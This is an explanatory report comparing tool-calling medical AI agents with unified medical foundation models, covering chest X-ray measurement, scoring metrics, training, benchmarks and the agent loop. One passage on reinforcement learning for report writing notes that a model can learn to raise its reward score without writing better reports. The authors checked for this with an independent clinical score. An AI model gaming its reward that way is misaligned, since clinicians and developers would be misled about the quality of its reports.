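# Medical AI agents that call clinical tools, compared with unified medical foundation models

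## What a tool-calling medical agent and a unified medical model are

Developers have two main ways to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works with the X-rays, scans, blood results, notes and records of conversations in a patient's file. A unified medical model is a single trained model that takes several kinds of clinical data and does several clinical tasks on its own. A medical agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, calls outside software while it works on a case, such as an image-measuring program, a search of treatment guidelines or the hospital's record system. Computer vision in general has the same two approaches. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between training a language model together with visual data and chaining ready-made visual tools to a language model.

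### One question, two routes

Doctors usually judge whether the heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the inner width of the chest. *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio* (Belde, Kettner and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 as the standard cut-off on a posterior-anterior (PA) film, which is taken with the X-ray beam entering through the patient's back.

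One part of a unified model turns the film into long lists of numbers, and another part uses those numbers to produce an answer word by word, such as "the heart is enlarged." The answer may include a ratio, which the model can generate the same way it generates the words, without measuring any widths.

An agent takes more steps. The language model receives the question and calls a tool that outlines the heart and the chest. It then passes the outlines to a second tool, which divides the heart's width, 15 cm, by the chest's width, 28 cm, to get 0.54. Because this ratio is above 0.5, the language model answers that the heart is enlarged. *RadAgents* (2025), which describes an agent system for chest X-rays, explains how one such measuring tool calculates the ratio. The tool finds the row of pixels where the heart outline is widest, then divides the distance between the outermost heart pixels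 by the distance between the outermost lung pixels on the same row.

*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) presents a working system of this sort, in which the language model never receives the X-ray. For one film, the agent gave a ratio of 0.42, which is normal. MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, gave about 0.6 for the same film, which indicates enlargement. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, gave 0.40 and reported no enlargement.

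The same team ran 1,946 test conversations about chest X-rays. When Gemini 3 Flash called the tools, 99.7% of replies matched the reference measurements, compared with 43.1% when it read the films directly. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference measurements came from the same software that the agent calls. The score therefore measures how faithfully each system reproduces that software's output, not how often it is right about the patient. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies. The software is probably a decent reference, since manual review supported its measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

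Even a correctly computed ratio of 0.54 may not show whether the heart is enlarged, because the cut-off depends on the view. The heart looks larger on an anterior-posterior (AP) film, where the beam enters from the front, so the tool that Lee and colleagues use raises the cut-off to 0.55. The same ratio can therefore mean "enlarged" on one view and "normal" on the other. The ratio also depends on how it is measured. Belde and colleagues found eight methods in the literature and tried five of them on ten patients. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 for one patient's film and from 0.44 to 0.52 for another's. The *RadAgents* rule introduces another variation by measuring the chest at the level where the heart is widest instead of where the chest is widest, which can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged.

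An enlarged heart shadow is not a diagnosis either. Wattanawongwon, Winijkul and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of echocardiographic abnormalities in asymptomatic individuals with increased cardiothoracic ratio*, studied 452 adults without symptoms whose cardiothoracic ratio was 0.5 or more. Ultrasound showed a structural abnormality in 52.7% of them. Cardiologists had chosen whom to send for ultrasound, so the share among all such adults may well differ.

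All of this applies to both designs. In the agent, the view, the method and the cut-off are written in the tool's code, where an engineer can read and change them. The unified model learns them from its training examples, where they are mixed in with everything else the examples contain.

### The basic terms

Model weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

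A modality is a kind of clinical data, such as X-ray, CT, pathology slides, lab tables or free text, and a multimodal model takes more than one of them. The FDA glossary applies "multimodal" both to a single network that processes everything and to a system that combines the outputs of separate networks, so a buyer who sees the word on a product sheet still has to ask which design the product uses.

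Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task by training it on more data, such as chest films with radiologists' reports. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones, which makes the good ones more likely. Developers can use either method to improve a unified model's diagnoses or an agent's choice of tools, and both methods change the model's weights. Retrieval looks up documents when a question arrives and adds the relevant text to the model's input. Because this doesn't change the weights, a hospital that adopts a new guideline can replace the document without retraining the model. Segmentation labels each pixel of an image with the structure it belongs to, which produces an outline, or mask, like the one around the heart in the example.

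A tool is anything outside the model's weights that the model can call for a result, such as a segmentation model, a guideline search, a calculator or a record system. Many tools are specialist models, trained for one narrow job such as outlining the optic disc or detecting fluid on a chest X-ray. The controller is the language model, with or without vision, that chooses tools, reads their outputs and writes the answer. Tool routing is the controller's choice of which tool to call next. The trajectory is the full record of the controller's steps on one case, including every call, returned result and the final answer.

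A medical agent is a system in which a language model chooses outside actions step by step to carry out a clinical task and uses their results. A unified medical model is one trained model that takes several kinds of clinical data as input and performs several clinical tasks with the same weights, without outside calls.

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead define a medical agent by six modules: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its own actions. They stress that such a system never observes the patient's condition directly and has to work from partial evidence, which helps explain why an agent might need a second tool call after seeing the result of the first. Reflection is hard to establish from outside the program, but anyone with a record of the agent's steps can check whether it called a tool and used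 the result.

*MedUAG* (2026) uses "unified" differently, to describe a model that both interprets and generates medical images. A model can be unified in the sense used in this report without being able to generate images.

### Cases near the border

If a model chooses whether to search, picks the search terms and can search again when the first results are poor, it is an agent with one tool. If the software instead runs a search on every question and pastes the results into the input, the model makes none of these choices, and the system is a model with retrieval. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar distinction to select 557 studies for review, excluding plain retrieval systems that lacked goal-directed work over several steps.

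A fixed pipeline falls outside the definition for the same reason. Lee and colleagues tested one by giving the language model all the measurements at once, with no choice of tools. With Gemini 3 Flash, 93.2% of the pipeline's replies matched the reference, against 99.7% of the agent's. So choosing tools improved the replies beyond what access to the measurements did, at least for that model. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the agent also gave better single replies, but the pipeline completed more whole conversations without an error (45.6% against 39.7%). A weak model's mistakes in choosing tools can cancel the benefit of seeing only the relevant evidence.

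Several copies of one model that debate a case are harder to classify. Fan and colleagues count collaboration between agents as a qualifying feature even without tools, and many papers call such a system "multi-agent". Under the definition here, it is not a medical agent because it takes no outside action. Debate may catch a reasoning error, but it can't supply the heart's width if no copy has measured it. The system becomes an agent if one of the copies is given access to the hospital's records.

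A general-purpose frontier model, meaning one of the most capable commercial models, can also read a scan directly. Without tools, it counts as a unified medical model in this comparison because the same weights handle images, text and many tasks, even though its developer did not build it for medicine. If the product around it runs web searches or image-processing code in the background, it is an agent. A tester has to switch those functions off to measure what the model can do alone.

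Such an experiment is a backbone-only test, in which the controller answers without its tools. The difference between its scores with and without them shows what the tools contributed. The comparison with Gemini 3 Flash above is close to this, but the model could see the film only when it had no tools.

The two terms therefore describe systems, not sets of weights. Gemini 3 Flash filled both roles in a single study. MedGemma read X-rays directly in that study, but the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which it played the doctor in 415 simulated text-only cases and had to question the patient and order examinations. In 2023, Li and colleagues asked whether a multimodal model could take over choosing tools, and what it would then still need tools for.

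### Four names that belong to different categories

AgentClinic, Agent Hospital, AMIE and MedAgent-Pro are different kinds of things, though lists of medical agents often present them side by side as if they were competing products.

- **AgentClinic** is a test environment. *AgentClinic* (2024) presents it as an open-source benchmark in which a doctor model questions a simulated patient, meaning a language model (in other studies sometimes an actor) that answers from a fixed case description.
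- **Agent Hospital** is a simulated hospital in which agents learn from the cases they treat, as the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes it.
- **AMIE** is Google's conversational system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses. Some lists have "AIME", which appears to be a misspelling of it.
- **MedAgent-Pro** is a diagnostic workflow that calls imaging tools.

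Only MedAgent-Pro is, as a whole, the kind of system described in the heart example. AgentClinic is a benchmark for testing medical agents, so the two can't be ranked against each other.

### Scoring a yes-or-no answer

Many of the experiments that compare the two designs use yes-or-no questions, such as whether an eye image shows glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is misleading when the disease is rare. If 10 of the 100 eye images in a test set show glaucoma, a program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but misses all 10 cases.

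Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of sick patients classified correctly and the share of healthy patients classified correctly. The program that always answers "no" gets 0% of the sick and 100% of the healthy right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

F1 looks only at the search for sick patients. It combines precision (how many flagged cases are real) and recall (how many real cases the system flags) in their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

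F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score also equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number of false flags and the number of missed cases. For the program that always answers "no", this is 0 / (0 + 0 + 10) = 0.

| Behaviour on the 100 images | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90% | 50% | 0 |
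| Always answers "yes" | 10% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Finds 8 of the 10 glaucoma cases, wrongly flags 9 of the 90 healthy eyes | 89% | 85% | 0.59 |

The useful program in the last row has a lower accuracy than the useless one in the first. F1 can also mislead, because it changes with the share of sick patients in the test set. If half of the 100 eyes had glaucoma and the useful program made errors at the same rates, its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%, but its F1 would rise from 0.59 to 0.84. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

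### What a designer has to settle

Developers first decide which abilities to train into the model. A model trained end to end can respond to everything in an image, including patterns that nobody has written a rule to measure, but as Li and colleagues point out, it needs curated data and expensive computation. Chaining existing tools avoids that expense, but the controller may fail to call the right tool, and a weak tool may return noise that misleads the controller. Li and colleagues assumed a controller that had not been trained to use tools. Developers can now train controllers for this, which makes it less clear how much they save by chaining tools.

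Which tools an agent needs depends on which results have to be exact, current or specific to the patient, such as a heart width, this year's guideline or yesterday's potassium level. Each added tool is another component that somebody has to validate and keep running.

An agent's design partly determines whether the language model or a tool makes a clinical judgement. In the system of Lee and colleagues, the measuring tool returns the ratio, the criterion and the conclusion, so a rule in code determines whether a heart is enlarged, while the language model selects the measurement and words the reply. Another designer could have the tool return only the two widths used to calculate the ratio and leave the judgement to the language model. Systems also differ in how much they leave to the clinician. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In assisted systems, a clinician confirms every decision.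 Cooperative systems plan and call tools, but the clinician can veto their decisions. Fully autonomous systems run a whole workflow and call on a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues judge that no current system is fully autonomous.

In daily use, the designs differ most in how a reviewer can check their answers. With a unified model, the reviewer has the film, the answer and perhaps an explanation that the model wrote. With an agent, the reviewer can also open the trajectory and see whether the outline drawn on the film follows the edge of the heart, but a person has to make that check. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may pass on a wrong measurement and that they have not established whether it can notice one. Fan and colleagues found that researchers assess the reliability of the process and the traceability of evidence less consistently than the final answer.

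## Training one model on many kinds of clinical data and tasks

A unified medical model usually has three parts: an encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers, a connector that converts those lists into a form the language model accepts, and the language model, which produces the answer. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that already work on everyday images and text, join them, and continue training on medical data.

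### From pixels to words

Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each one. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide gives HW/P² patches of P × P pixels. *Uni-Med* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so each image becomes 16 × 16 = 256 patches.

To make these numbers medically useful, developers often train the encoder on pairs of images and reports. They adjust its weights until the numbers for an X-ray are closer to the numbers for its own report than to those for other patients' reports. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder of their chest X-ray model this way before connecting it to a language model.

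The size of the input image limits how much detail the rest of the model can recover. In *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023) shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. On a chest film 43 cm across, each pixel then covers almost 2 mm, so a 2 mm nodule is about one pixel wide. The encoder in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, so each pixel covers about half a millimetre of the same film.

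A developer can give each modality its own encoder or use one for everything. A separate encoder can suit its data, for example by processing a CT scan as a solid block, but it needs its own training data and its own connection to the language model. Tu and colleagues warn that in such a system the weakest encoder limits any task that combines modalities. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hulu-Med*, chose a single encoder that treats flat images, 3D scans and video alike as sequences of patches. They write the whole model as one formula:

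y = Φ([g(f_v(v)); f_t(t)])

Here v is the image and t is the question. The encoder f_v represents the image patches as lists of numbers, and the connector g converts them. The tokenizer f_t splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model also represents as lists of numbers. The brackets join the two sequences, and the language model Φ generates the answer y one token at a time. If there is no image, the model uses only the text.

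The connector is often a small two-layer network that changes the length of each list to match the length of the language model's own lists. It can also shorten the sequence. Uni-Med joins every four neighbouring patches, so its 256 patches reach the language model as 64 tokens.

### Fitting a scan or a slide into the input

A CT study may contain hundreds of slices, and a digitised pathology slide is far too large for an encoder to process whole. MedGemma 1.5, a Google model with 4 billion weights, converts both into a series of ordinary images, each of which uses 256 tokens.

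The developers limited CT and MRI studies to 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens, to leave room for text within a limit of about 32,000 tokens. If a study has more slices, the software keeps some at equal intervals. It would keep one in four from a 340-slice study, so a very small lesion could fall between two of the kept slices.

CT raises a second problem because scanners record density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000, while the encoder accepts only 256 brightness levels in each color channel. Google's team assigned a different density range to each channel. Red covers −1,024 to 1,024, green covers −135 to 215 for soft tissue, and blue covers 0 to 80 for the brain and fresh bleeding. A difference of 20 units spans two or three brightness levels in the red channel but 64 in the blue one. MRI has no absolute scale, so the software maps each scan's own darkest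 and brightest values to the ends of the brightness range.

For pathology, the software finds the tissue on the slide and randomly picks a magnification of 5×, 10× or 20×. It then divides the tissue image into squares 896 pixels wide and keeps a random selection of at most 126. At 20×, where a pixel typically covers half a micrometre, 126 squares cover about 25 square millimetres, roughly a ninth of a piece of tissue 15 mm by 15 mm. At 5×, they could cover the whole piece, but each cell would show less detail.

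Hulu-Med drops visual tokens that repeat information, which removes up to 55% of the tokens in scans and videos. Other teams have moved from processing scans slice by slice to encoding the volume directly. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) traces this change through several models.

### Mixing the data and setting the tasks

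To train one model on many tasks, developers need to put every task in the same form. In instruction tuning, they write each training example as an instruction, some context and a question, with the desired answer as text. Tu and colleagues turned classification tasks into multiple-choice questions. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the input included the patient's history and six possible diagnoses, and the model had to generate the right one. They also turned the search for genetic variants into a choice between three classes of image. Most inputs contained one worked example to show the expected format, with a text placeholder instead of a picture so that the model didn't have to process a second image.

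The developers then decide how often each dataset appears in training. Tu and colleagues sampled datasets roughly in proportion to their size but included at least one example of every task in each training batch. Jiang and colleagues trained on 16.7 million samples: 9 million medical images with text, 4.9 million samples of medical text, and 2.8 million general samples, which help the model keep its everyday language and vision skills.

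Much of this data is synthetic. In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) combined 3.75 million open-source medical samples with 1.3 million synthetic ones. To produce about 100,000 long image captions, they gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the known diagnosis, an image with the abnormal region marked, and instructions based on what doctors look for. Doctors reviewed small pilot batches before the full run, which is a better safeguard against systematic mistakes in the method than against errors in individual captions.

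The order of training matters too. Jiang and colleagues first trained only the encoder and connector, on short captions of 2D images. They then trained all the weights on longer captions, and finally added 3D scans, video and the full range of tasks. Xu and colleagues found that early training on captions temporarily made their model worse at following instructions but improved its final results.

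Developers can also copy skills from other models through distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. For MedGemma 1.5, Google trained extra teachers on CT, MRI and pathology and distilled them into a single small model. These teachers do not run when a doctor uses the model.

### Rewarding good medical answers

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next token of a reference answer. Ranjit and colleagues point out that this treats a wrong coordinate like a harmless change of wording, and a missed life-threatening finding like a trivial one. *Med3D-R1* (2026) adds that models for 3D scans trained only on reference answers often overfit to surface patterns in those answers.

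Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer instead. In a common method, the model generates several answers to one question, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

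Rare conditions need extra weight because a model can get most of the reward by answering "normal". *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) multiplies each advantage by 1/(Kp), where K is the number of classes and p is the share of training examples in the correct class. With two classes, a class with 10% of the examples would get a weight of 5, capped at 3, and the common class would get 0.56. The method then rescales the weights to average one.

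For free-text reports, the developer has to define a good answer. Ranjit and colleagues combined three scores as the reward. One, GREEN, divides the number of correctly matched findings by that number plus the number of clinically significant errors, so a report with four matches and one such error scores 0.8. Because a model can learn to raise a score without writing better reports, the team also checked the results with CRIMSON, a clinical score they had not used as a reward, and it improved too. For pathology, Google used ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording, as both the reward and the test for MedGemma 1.5, so those results lack a separate check.

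Reinforcement learning does not always help. Xu and colleagues tried it on Lingshu with automatically checkable answers and saw no significant improvement.

### Med-PaLM M and its fourteen tasks

Google's Med-PaLM M, which Tu and colleagues presented in 2023, was the first large demonstration of the approach. The team started from PaLM-E, a model for robotics that combined language and vision, and trained all its weights on medical tasks. They made three sizes:

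| Total size | Language model | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| 84 billion | 62 billion | 22 billion |
| 562 billion | 540 billion | 22 billion |

The team also assembled MultiMedBench, a collection of 12 public datasets with over a million samples and 14 tasks. Three tasks involve answering written medical exam or literature questions, and three involve answering questions about radiology or pathology images. Another task is writing chest X-ray reports, and another is summarizing radiology reports. The other six are classification tasks, three on mammograms and one each on chest X-rays, skin lesions and genetic variants.

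Med-PaLM M beat earlier results on 5 of the 12 tasks for which the team found a comparable one, though the paper's abstract describes it as competitive with or better than the best earlier systems on all tasks. Each score comes from whichever of the three model sizes did best, so no single model achieved all of them.

| Task and measure | Best earlier system | Med-PaLM M, best size |
|---|---|---|
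| US medical exam questions (MedQA), accuracy | 86.5% | 69.7% |
| Radiology image questions (Slake-VQA), word overlap with the reference | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Chest X-ray reports, F1 over 14 findings | 44.2% | 53.6% |
| Breast-level mammogram classes, area under the curve | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Breast calcifications, F1 | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| Inserted or deleted DNA, F1 | 99.4% | 97.0% |

A larger language model improved performance on language tasks but not on image classification. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 29% to 46% to 70% across the three sizes, while F1 on skin lesion classification rose from 78% to 84% and then fell to 77%. Tu and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck was the vision encoder, which the two larger models share, and that low image resolution may also have contributed.

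Four radiologists in India then ranked reports on 246 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. One radiologist ranked each case, comparing the original radiologist's report with one from each of the three model sizes. The original came first in 37% of cases, the 84-billion-parameter model's report in 26%, the smallest model's in 19% and the largest model's in 18%. In a direct comparison, the raters preferred the 84-billion-parameter model's report to the original in 40.5% of cases.

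In a separate assessment, the radiologists found an average of 0.25 clinical errors and 0.12 omissions per report from the 84-billion-parameter model. Tu and colleagues consider the error rate similar to that of radiologists in an earlier study of the same dataset. But they excluded cases whose original reports mentioned several views or previous examinations. Radiologists routinely compare an image with older ones, so the test didn't cover a substantial part of their work.

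### The models of 2025 and 2026

Later developers reached similar breadth with much smaller models, and many released the weights. Google published MedGemma in 2025 in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. According to Google Research's *MedGemma*, a radiologist judged 81% of the smaller version's chest X-ray reports accurate enough to lead to similar patient management. The radiologist was not blinded, so this is weaker evidence than the Med-PaLM M ranking.

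Lingshu, from Alibaba and academic partners, has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. Xu and colleagues report that the larger one beat the next-best model by an average of 7.2 percentage points on seven sets of questions about medical images. Hulu-Med followed, with versions of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights that took between 4,000 and 40,000 GPU hours to train. It outperformed earlier open models on 27 of 30 benchmarks and GPT-4o on 16. Its largest version scored 34% on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions, compared with 45.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-4.1's stronger language model.

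CheXOne covers only chest X-rays, for which it writes reports, answers questions and marks where a finding is. Its developers used reinforcement learning for all three tasks. CARE-X has since scored higher on the question set ReXVQA, with 94.0% accuracy against CheXOne's 88.0%. CARE-X has a language model of only 3.8 billion weights and trained on about 5 million samples. It also has extra output layers that give a probability for a finding, so a hospital can set its own threshold for raising an alarm. Other models, including MedVersa and *ClinFusion* (2026), combine skills learned in training with outside tools.

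Google released MedGemma 1.5 on 13 January 2026 (Golden and Mahvar, 2026, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*). The technical report compares the model with its predecessor, with a general-purpose model of the same size (Alibaba's Qwen3-VL) and with Google's much larger general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test (scores in %) | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
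|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, exam questions | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| MedXpertQA, text and images | 18.8 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 74.4 |
| EHRQA, questions about patient records | 67.6 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| EyePACS, photographs of the retina | 64.9 | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Pathology multiple choice | 69.8 | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| MRI classification | 51.3 | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Slake-VQA, radiology image questions | 72.3 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 62.8 |

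Medical training therefore helped mainly on images. MedGemma 1.5, the small medical model, beat Gemini 3 Pro on retinal photographs, pathology and MRI, but even the small general-purpose model beat it on exam questions. Some of its lead on images comes from familiarity with the datasets. Of the tests in the table, the report marks only MedXpertQA as data that the developers had not used at any stage. For the rest, they held back the test cases, but the model could still learn patterns specific to each dataset. The gain on EHRQA has a similar explanation, because Google first added that dataset to the small model's training for version 1.5.

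Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). The larger version has 25.2 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, according to Faisal (2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router selects which groups of weights, or experts, process each token. The smaller version, E4B, scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5 (Redacción Médica, 2026, *MedGemma 2*). The training data include medical records, X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, heart tracings and surgical video, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026, *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行*).

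Google also trained MedGemma 2 to call tools. It can request a patient's history from a record system and write code for a clinical formula, and an outside program then runs the code. With those tools connected, the model acts as an agent's controller. On MedAgentBench, a test of multi-step work with patient records, Google reports scores of 86.3% for the larger version of MedGemma 2 and 81.3% for Gemma 4, the general-purpose model it builds on.

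### When tasks pull in different directions

Training on many tasks can make a model worse at some of them because of how training changes the weights. For each task, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Take a model with two weights and two tasks. Task A has the gradient (4, 1) and task B the gradient (−1, 1). Both losses fall if the second weight decreases, but the tasks disagree about the first weight. Their sum is (3, 2), so joint training moves the weights by −η(3, 2), where η is a small positive number. To a first approximation, each loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by this step:

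- Task A: −η(4 × 3 + 1 × 2) = −14η
- Task B: −η(−1 × 3 + 1 × 2) = +η

A's loss falls and B's rises, even though the model is training on both tasks. The update favors A because A's gradient is about three times as long as B's. If the developers give B double weight, the sum becomes (2, 3), and the losses change by −11η and −η, so both tasks improve. Changing how often each dataset appears has the same kind of effect. However, a large model has billions of weights and its gradients change at every step, so no fixed mixture can be right throughout training.

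Zhu, Hu and colleagues measured this conflict in the connector of a medical model, using 100 batches from each dataset. One of their measures compares the directions of two gradients. In the example it is the cosine of the angle between them, −3/√34 ≈ −0.51, and a negative value means that a step for one task hurts the other. A second measure compares their lengths:

2|a||b| / (|a|² + |b|²) = 2√34 / (17 + 2) ≈ 0.61

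This measure equals 1 when the tasks' gradients are equally long and approaches 0 when one is much longer. A third measure, calculated separately for each weight, is the size of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their sizes. The first weight scores |4 − 1|/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and the second, on which the tasks agree, scores 1. The team found conflict between tasks and also between datasets for the same task.

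To fix this, they replaced the single connector with five, each a two-layer network. A router receives an image token and a learned token that identifies the task, and calculates five weights that add up to 1. The language model then receives the weighted sum of the five outputs. Report writing and classification can thus weight the connectors differently for the same image, while still sharing knowledge that both need. In the example, A could make most of its changes in one connector and B in another, so that A's large gradient no longer cancels B's small one.

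Uni-Med uses this connector for six kinds of task on 12 datasets. The developers kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small set of weights added to the language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

The ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, used a single two-layer connector for all tasks as the baseline. The alternatives included a router that assigns each task its own expert, one that uses only the highest-scoring experts, and one that blends all five. Selecting or blending shared experts gave the broadest improvement across tasks, which supports the idea that tasks partly conflict and partly help each other. Zhu, Hu and colleagues report average gains of up to 8% over the baseline.

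That figure is an average of relative gains, not percentage-point gains, so low-scoring tasks can strongly influence it. A rise from 5 to 6 counts as 20%, while a rise from 50 to 54 counts as 8%. Part of the gain may also come from five connectors having more weights than one. The method does not address any conflict inside the language model.

### The case for one model

The most ambitious argument for a single model is that skills learned on one task improve another. Tu and colleagues tested this by training the 84-billion-parameter Med-PaLM M with and without chest X-ray classification. The model trained with classification wrote better reports on every measure, but never by more than one percentage point. The model that had learned only to write reports could also classify X-rays. Its F1 of 44% was higher than the jointly trained model's 37%, but its area under the curve, which measures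 how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was lower, at 74% against 78%.

Shared skills may matter more where data are scarce. Med-PaLM M identified tuberculosis in a set of 138 chest X-rays with up to 87.7% accuracy, without being trained to label the disease. A specialist system trained on that dataset reached 92.6%. Jiang and colleagues hoped for the same benefit when they used plentiful 2D images to prepare Hulu-Med for 3D scans and video. After this training, Hulu-Med beat the best competing model by 22.8% on questions about how a disease changes between 3D scans.

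A single model is also simpler to run. The compressed version of MedGemma 2 E4B needs 4 to 5 GB of memory and runs on a phone without a network connection, according to 自由時報. It can also transcribe a doctor's recorded dictation, so it doesn't need a separate speech model. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version, so a clinic would have to test it before using it.

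The third advantage is that a model without tools cannot choose the wrong one or misuse its result. This matters most for small models. 自由時報 reports that E4B succeeded on only 53.3% of MedAgentBench tasks, even after training in tool use. The larger version succeeded on about six in seven. Some of the failures may not have been caused by the tool calls, and a model without access to the records could not have attempted such tasks at all.

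### Where one model falls short

Measurement is the clearest weakness of unified models. Ranjit and colleagues gave measuring tools to a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and compared it with models that interpreted X-rays without them. Average F1 was 43.6 percentage points higher with the tools across five conditions whose identification depends on a measurement, such as an enlarged heart. The team had its own specially trained X-ray model but still used outside software for measurement. Training can reduce the problem for some tasks. After reinforcement learning, CARE-X could write out the coordinates of a finding almost as accurately as an output layer built for that purpose. MedGemma 1.5 also improved greatly at marking anatomy on chest X-rays, but the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones still averaged only 38% of their combined area.

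General medical models also remain worse than specialists at perceiving and locating small lesions, according to *Super-Generalist* (2026). The paper proposes building specialist knowledge into the model's architecture instead of consulting an outside specialist model, so the gap alone does not show which design is better.

A model's knowledge is also limited to its training data, so it will answer without a new guideline or last night's blood result unless these are included in the input. MedGemma 2 can use documents that a developer supplies, and Google reports over 94% accuracy for both versions on an internal test of this ability. Without a score on the same questions with no documents, the test does not show how much the documents improved accuracy.

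Retraining can add knowledge to a model but may weaken its existing abilities. When Google extended MedGemma to scans and slides, its score on Slake-VQA fell from 72.3% to 59.8%, and its accuracy on questions about biomedical literature fell from 73.4% to 67.6%. Google had also changed the wording of the test prompts, which sometimes had a large effect, so retraining may not fully explain the drops. The first generation of MedGemma shows a similar trade-off. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the 27-billion-parameter version with images scored 90.5% on patient records, against 86.3% for the text-only version, but 72% against 84% on African medical exam questions.

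Finally, a unified model is weak on modalities that its developers left out of training. On whole pathology slides, the first MedGemma scored 2.2% for overlap with the pathologist's wording, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2%. After training on about 336,000 slides, MedGemma 1.5 reached 49.4%, close to the best specialist system's 49.8%. Part of that gain came from learning the style of the reports in its training data. Few hospitals or research groups could collect that many examples of an unusual kind of scan, but a specialist model for it may already exist, and an agent would only need a way to call it.

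## Connecting a language model to clinical tools

A language model generates text, so it can't open a scan file or run a segmentation program itself. To call a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either writes another request or answers.

### The loop

Most medical agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (2022) starts from the set A of actions a model can take, such as running a search, and adds the set L of everything it can write, which gives Â = A ∪ L. A written thought changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the input for the next step.

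*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a language model can be connected to clinical tools in a chest X-ray agent. In one example, a user asks the agent to mark the main disease on a film.

1. The controller writes that it needs a diagnosis first and calls a classifier. The classifier returns 95% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), among other findings.
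2. The controller sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to a grounding tool, which finds the part of an image that matches a phrase. The tool returns the coordinates of a box.
3. The controller calls a display tool to show the box on the film, then answers.

When the user asks for an outline of the more affected lung, the controller infers from the box that the right lung is the more affected one and calls a segmentation tool for it.

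The weak point is the first step, where the controller selects the classifier's most likely finding as the main disease. The classifier's percentages measure how likely each finding is, not how serious it is, and every later step depends on this selection.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, write one round of the loop as two equations:

C_l, T_l = f(X, C_<l, E_<l; P)

E_l = {t(X, C_l) for each tool t in T_l}

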